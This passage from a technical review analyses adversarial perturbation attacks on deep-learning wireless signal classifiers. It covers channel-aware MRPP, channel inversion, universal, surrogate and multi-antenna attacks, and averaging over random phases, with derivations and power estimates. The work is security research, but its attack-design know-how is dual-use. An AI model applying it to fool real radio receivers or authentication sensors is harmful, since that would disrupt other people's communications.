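where the sums run over the samples, P is the power limit and the attacker finds γ by trial. Adding the power limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ and setting the derivative to zero at each sample gives

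a*(a d − γ d₀) + λ d = 0, and hence d = γ a* d₀ / (|a|² + λ).

Here a* is the complex conjugate of a, which has the same magnitude and an angle of opposite sign. Multiplying by a* cancels the channel's rotation, and the λ in the denominator keeps d from growing without limit where a is small.

Kim and colleagues call the last design maximum received perturbation power (MRPP). It multiplies the gradient by the conjugate and leaves out the division:

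d = α a* g, or for the whole window d = α G*g.

The receiver gets α|a|²g, the gradient g with each sample scaled by its squared channel gain |a|² and a common factor α. Each sample arrives with the right phase, but samples with a strong gain count for more, so the direction of the whole vector changes, although Kim and colleagues say it stays intact. They also say the perturbation's received power is maximised, but the most power would arrive if the attacker put everything into the sample with the strongest gain, whatever the gradient was there.

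The design maximises the first-order damage to the classifier. To first order, the received perturbation changes the loss by the inner product of the gradient with Gd, and the channel can move to the other side of that product:

Re⟨g, Gd⟩ = Re⟨G*g, d⟩ ≤ ‖G*g‖ ‖d‖.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Equality holds only when d points along G*g, so no other perturbation of the same transmitted power raises the loss more, to first order. By the chain rule, G*g is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the signal that leaves the attacker's antenna. MRPP is therefore the ordinary fast gradient method, computed at the transmitter, with the channel as an extra first layer of the network. For a targeted attack, only the sign changes.

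The MMSE design covers the range between the other two. With λ = 0 it is channel inversion. When λ is much larger than every |a|², all the denominators are nearly equal and d is proportional to a*d₀, which is MRPP. The attacker sets λ indirectly, because aiming for a stronger copy of d₀ (a larger γ) with the same power requires a larger λ. Kim and colleagues found that γ = 1.2 worked better than γ = 1, as one would expect if moving towards MRPP helps.

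A two-sample window is enough to compare the designs. Suppose the gains are 1 and 0.1, the gradient is 1 at both samples, and the attacker has one unit of power.

| Design | Sent | Received | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.07) | 0.78 |
| Inversion | (0.10, 0.995) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.20 |
| MMSE, λ = 1 | (0.98, 0.19) | (0.98, 0.02) | 1.000 |
| MRPP | (0.995, 0.10) | (0.995, 0.01) | 1.005 |

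Inversion puts 99% of its power into the faded sample, which only brings it level with the other one. MRPP instead puts 99% into the good sample and has five times the effect. Inversion would need about 14 dB more power to match it.

Sending d₀ uncorrected beats inversion here because both gains are positive, so the channel doesn't rotate either sample. If the channel also rotated both samples by 90 degrees, the effect in the first row would drop to zero and the other three would stay the same. An attacker therefore needs to correct for phase but can ignore differences in strength between samples.

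### The order of the attacks

Kim and colleagues present nearly all their results as curves of accuracy against PNR. At low PNR, the uncorrected perturbation barely lowers accuracy. Inversion lowers accuracy clearly less than targeted MRPP does. This ranking makes sense only if both attacks transmit the same power. At equal received power, inversion would deliver d₀ itself, which no other perturbation could beat to first order.

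The targeted version uses Sadeghi and Larsson's search for the label that needs the least power, but replaces g with G*g. The attacker then sends the chosen perturbation at the maximum allowed power.

The correction's effect is clearest in two non-targeted attacks. Both split the power into small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, with the channel included in the update. Because the attacker can send only one perturbation at a time, both then add up the steps and rescale the sum to the power limit. They differ only in that the "naive" attack steps along g and the other steps along G*g. The naive attack performed poorly, but at most PNRs the other performed best of all the attacks compared.

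Non-targeted MRPP also beat the targeted version and takes less computation. Kim and colleagues attribute its better performance to having more directions to choose from, because a targeted attack on eleven modulations can choose among only ten. When they lowered the SNR and kept the PNR fixed, accuracy under attack fell. Part of the reason must be that the perturbation is then stronger relative to the signal.

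### Attackers who know less

Kim and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the channel's statistical distribution but not its gains at the moment of the attack. The attacker draws N channels from that distribution and computes a perturbation for each as if it were the true channel. The attacker then takes the first principal component of the N perturbations, as Sadeghi and Larsson had done with perturbations for different input signals, and sends it at full power.

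How well this can work depends on whether the fading gain has a phase, which the papers leave unclear. Kim and colleagues write the gain as Rayleigh(0, 1), which read literally is a positive number with no phase. All N perturbations would then resemble g, and so would their principal component. In the usual model the gain is complex, and every phase is equally likely. If the phases are also independent from sample to sample, the perturbations have no common shape, and with many draws the principal component shrinks to the one sample where the gradient is largest, with an arbitrary phase. Kim and colleagues write that the channel changes the perturbation's phase, which suggests complex gains, but then their method has little common structure to extract.

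The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. The vectors v and −v describe the data equally well, but if one raises the loss, the other lowers it. The algorithm as printed does not specify which to use. An attacker could choose by trying both on simulated channels.

Kim and colleagues next dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the input. They built universal perturbations from 40 signals collected earlier. One method computes a perturbation for each signal and takes the principal component of the 40 perturbations. Another uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses each perturbation to four numbers and the other reconstructs it from them. They trained it on 2,000 perturbations computed without a channel. To build an attack, they average the compressed versions of 40 perturbations, reconstruct one perturbation from the average and multiply it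 by the conjugate of the channel.

When the attacker knew the exact channel, the autoencoder version beat all the other limited-information attacks. It even beat channel inversion, which requires the attacker to know the exact input as well as the channel. The principal-component version beat inversion only at high PNR. When the attacker knew only the channel's distribution, the two versions performed about equally.

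Kim and colleagues finally dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the network. The attacker instead trains a substitute on other data, computes a universal perturbation for it and relies on that perturbation also working on the real classifier. A substitute with the same architecture gave results similar to those of the attacks with limited channel information. A substitute with one additional hidden layer of 256 units did much worse, and at high PNR its perturbation was only about as effective as the uncorrected one.

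Kim and colleagues conclude that knowing the channel matters more than knowing the input. The comparison supports this for their simulated channel, where the attacker has to know 128 complex gains, as many as there are complex samples in the signal.

### Two receivers

A radio transmission reaches every receiver in range. Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers whose classifiers had the same architecture but different training data. A perturbation fitted to receiver 1's channel had no effect on receiver 2. The channel is a more likely cause than the difference between the networks, because perturbations from a substitute with the same architecture had carried over reasonably well.

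The result also follows mathematically if the gains are complex and independent. At receiver 1, the 128 contributions to the change in loss all have the right phase and add up. At receiver 2, each has a random phase, and if the gradient is about equally strong everywhere, the total is typically a sixteenth as large. Random noise of the same power would change the loss there by about as much.

An attacker may want to fool several receivers at once, for instance a set of sensors that together authenticate users. Kim and colleagues tried two designs. The first computes a separate perturbation for each receiver and sends a weighted sum. The second combines the channel-corrected gradients of all receivers before choosing a label,

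d ∝ w₁G₁*g₁ + w₂G₂*g₂,

and then picks the target label that fools the most receivers. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled both. The joint design won at every PNR, probably because it pushes both classifiers towards the same label, while the separate designs can pull in different directions.

Equal weights worked best when both channels had the same statistics. When the second channel's fading parameter was twice as large, weights of two thirds and one third worked best, giving the weaker channel more of the power. The two corrected gradients are nearly perpendicular in this channel model, so an equally weighted attack on both receivers delivers only half of the useful power to each, 3 dB less than an attack on one receiver.

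### Several antennas

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, gave the attacker more antennas but no more total power. Dividing the power equally among separate, uncoordinated attackers did not reduce accuracy any further. A single attacker with two antennas gained little by using the better one for the whole window, even with perfect advance knowledge of which was better. Switching at each sample to the antenna with the strongest gain clearly outperformed the other attacks and improved with the number of antennas, though less so at high PNR. Gaussian noise sent through the same switching scheme had little effect on accuracy.

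One of the negative results may come from how the algorithm divides power among the antennas. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the best attacker sends a*g from all antennas at once, each with its own a. A variant that gives more power to the antennas with better channels is close to this, yet it did no better than a single antenna. In the printed algorithm, the weights multiply amplitudes and add up to one. Two equally good antennas therefore each get half the amplitude, or a quarter of the power, which leaves half of the permitted power unused. This 3 dB loss would cancel the gain expected from the second antenna.

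### Does each sample have its own gain?

In all these simulations, every sample of the perturbation has a fading gain of its own, and the papers mention no correlation between neighbouring samples. Real channels change much more slowly. In the standard model that TU Berlin's *Generating Fading Channels* implements, the correlation between the gains at two moments is

J₀(2π f_D τ),

where τ is the time between them, f_D is the maximum Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by motion) and J₀ is a Bessel function that starts at 1 and first reaches zero when its argument is about 2.4.

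Realistic values for f_D are small. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Joint Wireless Signal Enhancement and Recognition* (2025), which uses a newer simulated dataset, lists a Doppler shift of 70 Hz at a carrier of 1 GHz. This corresponds to a car travelling at 21 metres per second. With that shift and a million samples per second, the gains at the first and last of 128 samples have a correlation of 0.999. For neighbouring samples to be uncorrelated, the Doppler shift would have to be about 380 kHz and the speed about 115 kilometres per second.

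The dataset in that paper has a much lower sampling rate, 30 kHz, so a window lasts over four milliseconds and the correlation from one end to the other drops to 0.3. Even then, the gain drifts smoothly and is nearly the same for neighbouring samples. The legitimate signals in RML2016.10a also pass through a smoothly varying channel, with multipath and slow drifts in frequency. Kim and colleagues thus combine a signal sent through a fairly realistic channel with a perturbation sent through a channel unlike almost any real radio path.

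A diagonal G with unequal entries can realistically describe a frequency offset, which an attacker who knows it can cancel with the conjugate of G. It can also describe the channel in wifi and 4G, which divide data among many narrow subcarriers, each with its own gain. That second use doesn't fit VT-CNN2, because its inputs are samples in time.

The choice of channel model affects the channel-unaware baseline most. With independent random phases, an uncorrected perturbation loses its shape in every window, and its first-order effect is typically a sixteenth of what it would be without a channel. The baseline then works about as well as noise of equal power. In a slow channel without strong echoes, the perturbation keeps its shape and rotates by a single angle φ, so its effect is proportional to cos φ. If all angles are equally likely, a third of them preserve at least half of the effect.

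The first-order effect still averages to zero over all angles, but accuracy falls on average, because greater confidence in already correct answers at unfavourable angles does not offset the errors at favourable ones. At the same received power, an attacker who ignores a slow channel should therefore do more damage than the baseline in Kim and colleagues' plots. Guessing the phases is not feasible when there are 128 independent ones, but against a slow channel the attacker could send the perturbation in four successive windows, rotating it by a further quarter turn each time. One of the four would be within 45 degrees of the right angle and keep at least 71% of the effect.

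The same change of model would affect the other results:

- With one gain for the whole window, inversion, MMSE and MRPP become the same attack. Each turns d₀ back by the channel's angle and sends it at full power, and inversion's 14 dB disadvantage in the two-sample example disappears.
- Selectivity becomes partly a matter of position. If two receivers have similar networks and equally strong channels, a perturbation fitted to one keeps at least half its effect on the other for a third of all phase differences. With opposite phases, their demands on a joint perturbation largely cancel.
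- Sample-by-sample antenna switching turns into choosing one antenna for the whole window, which brought only a slight gain.

Strong echoes make G non-diagonal, but the Cauchy–Schwarz argument holds for any linear channel, so the best first-order attack is still G*g. Multiplying by G* now means filtering the gradient with the channel's impulse response, conjugated and reversed in time. Inverting the channel would again waste power, here on frequencies that the echoes have cancelled. The derivation of MRPP therefore holds well beyond the simulation Kim and colleagues used to test it, but their curves do not show how much it gains over an uncorrected attack in a realistic channel.

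### Reflecting surfaces and later designs

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Covert Communications via Adversarial Machine Learning and Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces* (Kim, Erpek and colleagues, 2021), uses a single gain. It simulates a sender whose signal reaches both a friendly receiver and an eavesdropper by way of a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel of many small elements that each reflect radio waves with an adjustable phase. The eavesdropper's network only distinguishes signal from noise. The sender adds a perturbation to its own signal to make the network classify it as noise, so this is a same-transmitter attack.

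The eavesdropper receives c(x + d) + n, where x is the signal, d is the perturbation, n is noise, and the single complex number c combines the path to the surface, the reflection and the path onwards. Multiplying the gradient by c* only rotates it by one angle. The sender also chooses, from sixteen reflection patterns, the one that gives the largest difference between the friendly receiver's accuracy and the eavesdropper's. The choice of pattern mattered most when the perturbation had little power, and the perturbation itself mattered most when it had more. In one layout, the friendly receiver detected the signal every time with the best pattern but only 30% of the time with another, and the perturbation did not affect its detection. The sender has to know the channel from the surface to the eavesdropper, which Kim and colleagues admit is difficult in a real system.

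Larger surfaces make that harder. *Navigating the Dual-Use Nature and Security Implications of Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces*, a 2025 survey, warns that with many elements and a fast-changing channel, there are enormous numbers of coefficients to estimate and transmissions needed to measure them. Researchers still study attacks through such surfaces, mostly on systems that learn to encode and decode messages. *Adversarial Attacks Against Double RIS-Assisted MIMO Systems-based Autoencoder in Finite-Scattering Environments* (2024) reports that computed perturbations did more harm than conventional jamming when the attacker knew the network. *Secure Distributed RIS-MIMO over Double Scattering Channels* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines attack and defence with several surfaces.

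*Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) tests perturbations that a sender adds to its own signal to mislead an eavesdropper's modulation classifier. In the simulations, the classifier distinguishes 26 modulations, and the signal passes through one of five channels: noise only, a static channel, or one of three types of fading.

Recent work on other kinds of neural receiver still assumes synchronisation. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) adds the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas, with perfect timing and frequency. The paper acknowledges that a jammer's own channel limits which perturbations can arrive, so its results do not show that the attack could be carried out over the air. It also notes that the receiver might estimate the jammer's channel too, a possibility that Kim and colleagues do not consider.

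In November 2026, *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* added several of the missing effects to a simulated attack on a learned communication link, including frequency offset, timing offset and errors in the attacker's knowledge of the channel. For each channel, it compared the share of wrongly decoded blocks with and without the attack under the same conditions, which separates the attack's damage from the channel's. The attack still worked across these conditions, but fading, inaccurate channel knowledge, synchronisation errors and path loss all affected its strength.

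## Perturbations fitted to the wrong channel: Sinha and Soysal, 2023

The strongest attacks in Kim and colleagues' simulations need the exact channel gain at every sample, which an attacker can't easily measure for someone else's receiver. In *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, presented at the military communications conference MILCOM, Sinha and Soysal of Virginia Tech tested how well the maximum received perturbation power (MRPP) attack works when the attacker knows less than this or assumes the wrong distance. In the abstract, they attribute the attacks' lack of robustness mainly to distance and write that attacks are likely to fail without a precise estimate of it. The simulations show that distance matters, but they also contain signs of a different problem that a better distance estimate would not solve.

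### The six scenarios

The target is the one Kim and colleagues used, VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a signals with an SNR of 10 dB. Sinha and Soysal model the path from attacker to receiver in three ways: Rayleigh fading alone, fading with lognormal shadowing, and fading with shadowing and path loss. In the full model, the gain at one sample is

a = √(K (d₀/d)^γ ψ) · h,

where h is the fading gain, ψ the shadowing, d the distance and γ the path-loss exponent. The constant K and the reference distance d₀ are both 1. For each of the three models, the attacker knows either the exact gains or only their statistics, which makes six scenarios.

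In the scenario with path loss and only statistical knowledge, the attacker knows the distributions of fading and shadowing but must guess the distance and the path-loss exponent. Earlier work assumed the attacker knew both values. Here the attacker assumes a distance of 10 and an exponent of 2.7, the values from Kim and colleagues' simulations, while the true values vary.

The paper also specifies the distribution of h, which Kim and colleagues had left unclear. The real and imaginary parts are independent Gaussian variables, each with a variance of 0.5, so the fading has an average power of 1 and every phase is equally likely. As before, the channel is a diagonal matrix in which each of the 128 samples has its own gain.

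All the perturbations are universal, and the attacker builds them from 40 training signals with Kim and colleagues' principal-component method. The MRPP correction uses the real channel gains when the attacker knows the channel exactly, and 40 randomly drawn channels when the attacker knows only its statistics. For comparison, Sinha and Soysal also tested the universal perturbation with no channel, which is the attacker's best case, and through the channel without correction.

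### How much power the distance costs

With exact knowledge, the attack worked about equally well in all three channel models. Shadowing helped it slightly at received PNRs below −5 dB and hurt it at higher ones. This would make sense if the shadowing varies between windows while the average PNR stays fixed. A few windows would then receive a strong perturbation even when the average is low, and a few would receive a weak one even when it is high.

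Path loss made almost no difference, because the attacker simply raised the transmit power until the perturbation arrived as strong as before. Sinha and Soysal list the power this takes for a received PNR of 0 dB, with the exponent at 2.7:

| True distance | Needed with exact knowledge | Sent with statistical knowledge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 dB | 4 dB | 28 dB too much |
| 4 | −7 dB | 4 dB | 11 dB too much |
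| 10 | 4 dB | 4 dB | none |
| 64 | 26 dB | 4 dB | 22 dB too little |
| 100 | 30 dB | 4 dB | 26 dB too little |

The paper gives no reference level for these powers, so only the differences between them are informative. These differences match the path-loss formula, 27 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, to within about 1 dB. The attacker with statistical knowledge always transmits at 4 dB, which is the right power for a distance of 10. At a distance of 100, the perturbation arrives with about 1/400 of the intended power.

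Errors in the exponent have the same effect. At a distance of 10, each 0.1 added to the exponent adds another decibel of loss. The attacker with exact knowledge needs −7 dB at an exponent of 1.6, 4 dB at 2.7, 15 dB at 3.8, 26 dB at 4.9 and 37 dB at 6. The attacker who assumes 2.7 always sends 4 dB, which is 11 dB too much at an exponent of 1.6 and 33 dB too little at 6.

At PNRs of 0 dB and below, the statistical attack failed when the true distance was 20 or 100, or when the true exponent was 4. By the formula, these errors make the received perturbation 8, 27 and 13 dB weaker than intended. The plots' horizontal axis is labeled as received PNR, but for this attack it must be the PNR the attacker was aiming for, because distance could not make a difference if the perturbation arrived at the stated PNR.

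An attacker who overestimates the loss sends too much power. The statistical attack succeeded when the true exponent was 2.2 or less, and it improved at distances below 10. Sinha and Soysal warn that the extra power makes the attack easier to detect, though they did not test a detector. At an exponent of 2.2, the excess is 5 dB, and the perturbation still arrives 5 dB weaker than the legitimate signal. At a distance of 1, the excess is 28 dB and the perturbation arrives 18 dB stronger than the signal, so a receiver would detect it just by monitoring its input power.

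### Path loss on amplitude or on power

The square root in the formula for a corrects the earlier model. In a footnote, Sinha and Soysal point out that the standard path-loss formula gives the ratio of received to transmitted power. A channel gain multiplies the amplitude, and power is proportional to amplitude squared, so the gain should contain the square root of the path loss.

Kim and colleagues multiply the amplitude by (d₀/d)^γ without taking the square root, which doubles the loss in decibels. With the exponent of 2.7 that they chose to represent urban cellular radio, the loss is 54 dB instead of 27 at a distance of 10, and 108 dB instead of 54 at a distance of 100. Leaving out the root is equivalent to using an exponent of 5.4. It also doubles the spread of the shadowing in decibels, because the root should apply to ψ too. Kim and colleagues use the same formula and values in their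 study of several antennas.

The extra 27 dB applies equally to every sample and attack, so it does not change which attack does best. It shifts the published curves only if Kim and colleagues measured the PNR at the attacker's antenna, because the extra loss cancels out if they measured it at the receiver. If the curves are shifted, the attacks look 27 dB weaker than they would with standard path loss, and anyone using the curves to estimate the transmitter power an attack needs would overestimate it by a factor of 500.

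### Too weak, or out of phase

Kim and colleagues had already noted that a channel can defeat a perturbation in two ways, by making it too weak or by "tilting" it in another direction. To first order, the perturbation changes the loss by

ρ ‖g‖ √P,

where g is the gradient, P is the received energy of the perturbation, and ρ is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how well the received perturbation lines up with the gradient.

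Path loss changes only P, so an attacker with a strong enough transmitter can make up for it completely. Path loss also weakens random-noise jamming by the same number of decibels, so a failure at long distance does not mean that the perturbation has the wrong shape.

With an independent random phase error at each sample, ρ is typically about 1/16 in magnitude and equally likely to be positive or negative. Restoring the original effect would take 24 dB more power. Starting from a received PNR of 0 dB, that would make the perturbation 14 dB stronger than the signal, which is ordinary jamming. When ρ is negative, the first-order effect favours the correct answer, and more power strengthens that effect.

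The scenario with fading and shadowing but no path loss suggests that phase is the bigger problem. The attack with statistical knowledge had no distance to misjudge there, yet it still did much worse than the attack with exact knowledge. Sinha and Soysal attribute this to the fixed transmit power, which can explain some of the loss. With exact knowledge, the attack puts more power into samples with strong channel gains, which in Rayleigh fading delivers about 3 dB more for the same transmitted power. Shadowing also leaves some windows with a weak perturbation. But most of the loss probably comes from the random phases, which leave the 40 corrected perturbations with almost no common shape for the principal component to capture. A longer distance then weakens a perturbation that has already lost most of its advantage over noise.

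The experiment cannot settle how much each cause contributes, because the two attackers differ in both respects. One has the right phases and as much power as the distance requires, while the other has neither. The attack with exact knowledge could hardly have failed at long range, since Sinha and Soysal held its received power constant. (This must involve a separate scaling step. In their formula for the corrected perturbation, any factor common to all samples cancels, so the formula alone would give the same transmit power at every distance.)

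Testing an attacker with exact phases and a fixed transmit power would have isolated the effect of distance. Testing phases that are only partly wrong, as they would be after a noisy measurement, would also have been useful. If the phase errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ radians, the first-order effect is multiplied on average by e^(−σ²/2). A standard deviation of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the effect, and 60 degrees leaves 58%, so even a rough measurement of the channel would help the attacker a lot. The comparison also omits Gaussian noise of equal power, so it does not show whether the statistical attack was any better than a jammer.

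The title is therefore too broad. The data show that one attack, which uses channel statistics in one way and transmits at a fixed power, works poorly in a channel where every sample has its own random phase. The attack with exact channel knowledge is also channel-aware, and it remained effective. The paper's emphasis on precise distance estimates is also hard to defend. A 10% error in distance changes the received power by about 1 dB, and a twofold error changes it by 8 dB. If the shadowing parameter of 8 means a standard deviation of 8 dB, shadowing causes errors as large as a twofold distance error, and measuring the distance exactly would not remove them. An attacker with spare power can add a safety margin, at a higher risk of detection.

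### Better use of the statistics

In a follow-up paper from November 2023, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, Sinha and Soysal replaced the principal component with a neural network, the generator, which turns random numbers into a new perturbation for every transmission. "CDI" stands for channel distribution information. During training, each perturbation passes through a randomly drawn channel, and the generator learns to produce perturbations that increase the classifier's loss after they pass through the channel. Two other networks train the generator to make the received perturbation resemble both Gaussian noise and a gradient perturbation that has not been through a channel.

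This attack needed about 3 dB less received PNR (about half the power) than the statistical MRPP attack to bring the classifier to the same accuracy. Restoring the phases is unlikely to explain the improvement. If each sample's gain has an independent, uniformly random phase, as in the earlier paper, the perturbation's phases arrive random whatever the attacker sends. An attacker who knows only the channel's statistics therefore cannot align the perturbation with the gradient, and can only choose how to divide the power among the 128 samples.

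Sinha and Soysal first describe the channel as slowly fading, with a single coefficient, but in training they draw a separate gain for each sample. With a single coefficient, the attacker would have only one unknown angle instead of 128.

How much statistical knowledge helps an attacker depends heavily on the channel. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in simulation for a different target, the channel reports that a phone sends to its base station. The phone measures the channel from known pilot signals, and a neural network compresses the result. The attacker transmits during the pilots to corrupt the measurement. Zhai and colleagues gave the attacker the same transmit energy with and without exact channel knowledge, kept the average path gain constant, and tested both versions on the same ten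 channels. This removes the difference in transmit power that complicates Sinha and Soysal's comparison.

Sinha and Soysal measured the error in the reconstructed channel relative to the channel's own energy, which was −10.8 dB without an attack. When the attacker's direct path carried ten times as much power as the scattered ones, an attacker with exact channel knowledge raised the error to 1.3 dB and one with only statistical knowledge raised it to 0.8 dB, so exact knowledge helped little. With scattered paths only, the error was again 1.3 dB with exact knowledge, but only −8.6 dB with statistical knowledge.

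The attack also worked when trained on the wrong channel statistics. Zhai and colleagues trained one version for a direct path about 1.6 times as strong as the scattered ones, then used it unchanged on the channel where the ratio was ten. The error was 2.0 dB, compared with 2.8 dB for an attack trained on the right ratio. Their attacker has 32 antennas, shares the phone's timing and carrier frequency, and knows the direction and phase of the direct path. To predict that phase, a real attacker would need to know the path length to within a few centimetres. Still, a rural or rooftop attacker with a clear view of the receiver is in a much better position than Rayleigh fading suggests, because most of the channel stays the same from one moment to the next.

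In *Robustness Assessment of DL-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Model via Channel-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also optimise perturbations against modulation classifiers over random channels. For channels with only Gaussian noise, they combine the gradients from many random draws of the channel. Under Rayleigh fading the draws differ too much for that, so they sort the draws into groups of correlated samples and optimise within each group. They tested the method in simulated and physical channels.

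### A copy of the classifier, trained somewhere else

All these attackers know the target network. An attacker who doesn't know it can train a substitute, or surrogate, and hope that perturbations computed for the surrogate also fool the target. The surrogate's training signals have to come over the air, through a different channel from the target's. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*. They used a simpler target, a network that decides from 16 IQ samples whether a QPSK signal is present or only noise.

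The network belongs to a radio that uses a frequency when the licensed user, here called the emitter, is silent. The attacker also listens to the emitter and watches whether the radio transmits. If it does, it must have classified its input as noise, so the attacker labels its own recording from that moment as noise. With enough labelled recordings, the attacker trains the substitute, then uses the targeted MRPP attack to make the radio classify the emitter's signal as noise. In most runs the attacker still knows the channel to the radio and the radio's exact input.

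Kim and colleagues placed the emitter and the radio a distance of 1 apart and moved the attacker. In one set of positions, the attacker stayed 0.5 from the emitter, so the substitute remained the same, while its distance to the radio grew from 0.5 to 1.5. As expected, the attack needed more power as that distance grew. In another set, the attacker stayed 0.5 from the radio while its distance to the emitter grew from 0.5 to 1.5. The path to the radio kept the same statistics and only the substitute changed, and the highest success rate the attack reached at any power fell as the attacker moved away from the emitter.

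Kim and colleagues conclude that training the substitute on signals from a different channel severely limits the attack. One of their results doesn't fit this well. The substitute trained at a distance of 1 from the emitter, where the attacker receives signals with the same distribution as the radio does, did worse than the one trained at 0.5. A strong, clean training signal seems to have mattered more than a matching channel. The path-loss formula probably exaggerates the effect because it omits the square root, so moving from 0.5 to 1.5 weakens the training signal by 26 dB instead of 13.

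The attacker must also choose a transmit power without access to the real classifier. Too much power makes the attack fail, because the perturbation must cancel part of the signal, and an overly strong one looks like a signal itself. This problem is specific to hiding a signal, which is one reason to be careful about applying the results to modulation classifiers. Using the substitute classifier to find the smallest sufficient power worked poorly compared with sending at the maximum allowed. Success fell further when the attacker computed the perturbation from its own received signal instead of the radio's input.

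Adding hidden layers to the substitute made almost no difference, but in Kim and colleagues' earlier work on modulation classifiers, one extra layer weakened the attack considerably. An attacker who is unsure of the architecture can also train several substitutes. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* tested this against learned communication links. Increasing the number of substitutes from four to ten raised the receiver's errors at most noise levels, but a further increase to fourteen added little.

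## Perturbations trained over random phases and channels: Bahramali and colleagues, 2021

An attacker who cannot measure the channel can look for a perturbation that works well on average over the channels it might pass through. Kim and colleagues, and Sinha and Soysal, tried this by computing a separate perturbation for each simulated channel and extracting what the results had in common. Expectation over transformation, a method from image recognition, is more direct because it includes the random channels in the optimisation.

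### Averaging over distortions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted to make objects that an image classifier misreads from any viewpoint. A perturbation computed for one fixed image often stops working when the camera moves. They therefore choose a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotation, rescaling, changes of lighting and camera noise, and maximise

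E_{t∼T} [log P(y_target | t(x′))],

the average log-probability of the wrong answer they want, where x′ is the altered image. A penalty keeps t(x′) close to t(x) on average. The average has no closed form, so every step of the optimisation draws new transformations and follows the gradient through them.

On 1,000 images, with 1,000 random transformations each, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. The method also worked on real objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. Athalye and colleagues warn that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, that the perturbation is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and that some ranges are too wide for any perturbation to work.

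With a separate transmitter, the distortions act on the perturbation d alone. One round of the method for radio would look like this:

1. Draw a signal x, noise n, a gain a, a phase θ, a delay τ and a frequency offset f (as a fraction of the sample rate).
2. Compute what the classifier would receive: r_k = x_k + a e^(j(θ + 2πfk)) d_(k−τ) + n_k.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at r, multiply it by the conjugate of the channel factor and shift it back by τ.
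4. Average the result over many draws, move d a small step along the average and rescale it to the power limit.

Step 3 applies G* to the gradient, as in Kim and colleagues' attack with a known channel, but here the same d has to work in every draw.

### What averaging over phase can achieve

To first order, the average change in the loss is Re⟨g, E[G]d⟩, where g is the gradient, E[G] is the average channel, and d is the perturbation. The best perturbation therefore points along E[G]*g. If every relative phase θ is equally likely, E[G] is zero, and no choice of d has a first-order effect on average. Image transformations are easier for the attacker to handle, because moving a camera does not reverse a perturbation's sign.

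What remains is second order. Write the signals as 256 real numbers, let J be a rotation of every sample by 90 degrees, and let Q be the loss curvature, the matrix of second derivatives. The received perturbation is cos θ · d + sin θ · Jd. In the second-order approximation of the loss, the terms with cos θ, sin θ and their product average to zero, while cos²θ and sin²θ each average to one half. This leaves

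average change ≈ ¼ [dᵀQd + (Jd)ᵀQ(Jd)].

If the loss curves upwards, a perturbation raises it more at a favourable phase than it lowers it at the opposite phase, and the formula measures the difference. An attacker who doesn't know the phase can exploit only this difference.

The first-order effect grows with the perturbation's amplitude, but the second-order effect grows with its power. Cutting the power to a hundredth leaves an attacker who knows the phase with a tenth of the effect, and one who doesn't with only a hundredth. Attacking without phase knowledge therefore takes more power, and the disadvantage is greatest for weak perturbations. (The average gradient is also zero at d = 0, so the optimisation should start from a small random perturbation.)

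Such an attack can still do much better than noise. In a network with piecewise linear layers, the usual cross-entropy loss curves only because of how it combines the scores. With eleven modulations, it curves in at most 10 of the 256 directions, or 20 counting rotated copies. Random noise spreads its power over all 256. For one known input, the best small perturbation therefore raises the average loss at least 256/20, or nearly 13, times as much as noise of equal power. This guarantee doesn't extend to a universal perturbation, because the curved directions differ between inputs.

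Average loss differs from accuracy, so it helps to also count the phases at which a perturbation causes an error. Suppose the network's scores respond linearly, and a perturbation with the right phase is just strong enough to cause one particular error. At a random phase, it almost never succeeds. With twice the power it succeeds at a quarter of all phases, and with four times the power at a third. The share never exceeds one half, because at the other phases the perturbation shifts the scores toward the correct answer.

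To succeed at every phase, a perturbation has to cause different errors at different phases. Suppose four wrong answers have equally strong, mutually perpendicular gradients, and the attacker spaces their most favourable phases 90 degrees apart. Each answer gets a quarter of the power, a loss of 6 dB, and the actual phase can be 45 degrees from the nearest favourable one, a loss of another 3 dB. In this idealised case, an attacker who doesn't know the phase needs 9 dB more power to be certain of success than one who does.

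### Which channel statistics are useful

The same calculation shows when an attacker can use channel statistics. In the table, every channel has an average power gain of one.

| Channel model | Average gain | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh amplitudes, always positive | 0.89 | The full shape of the gradient |
| Direct path ten times as strong as the scattered ones, with known phase | 0.95 | The full shape of the gradient |
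| One complex Rayleigh gain for the whole window | 0 | A shape, but not its phase |
| Independent complex Rayleigh gain for each sample | 0 | Only the power of each sample |

If fading changes only amplitudes, the attacker can send the gradient uncorrected and lose about 1 dB compared with a channel without fading. With a strong direct path, the loss is less than half a decibel, which fits Zhai and colleagues' finding that exact channel knowledge added little in that case. Both results depend on the attacker knowing the phase.

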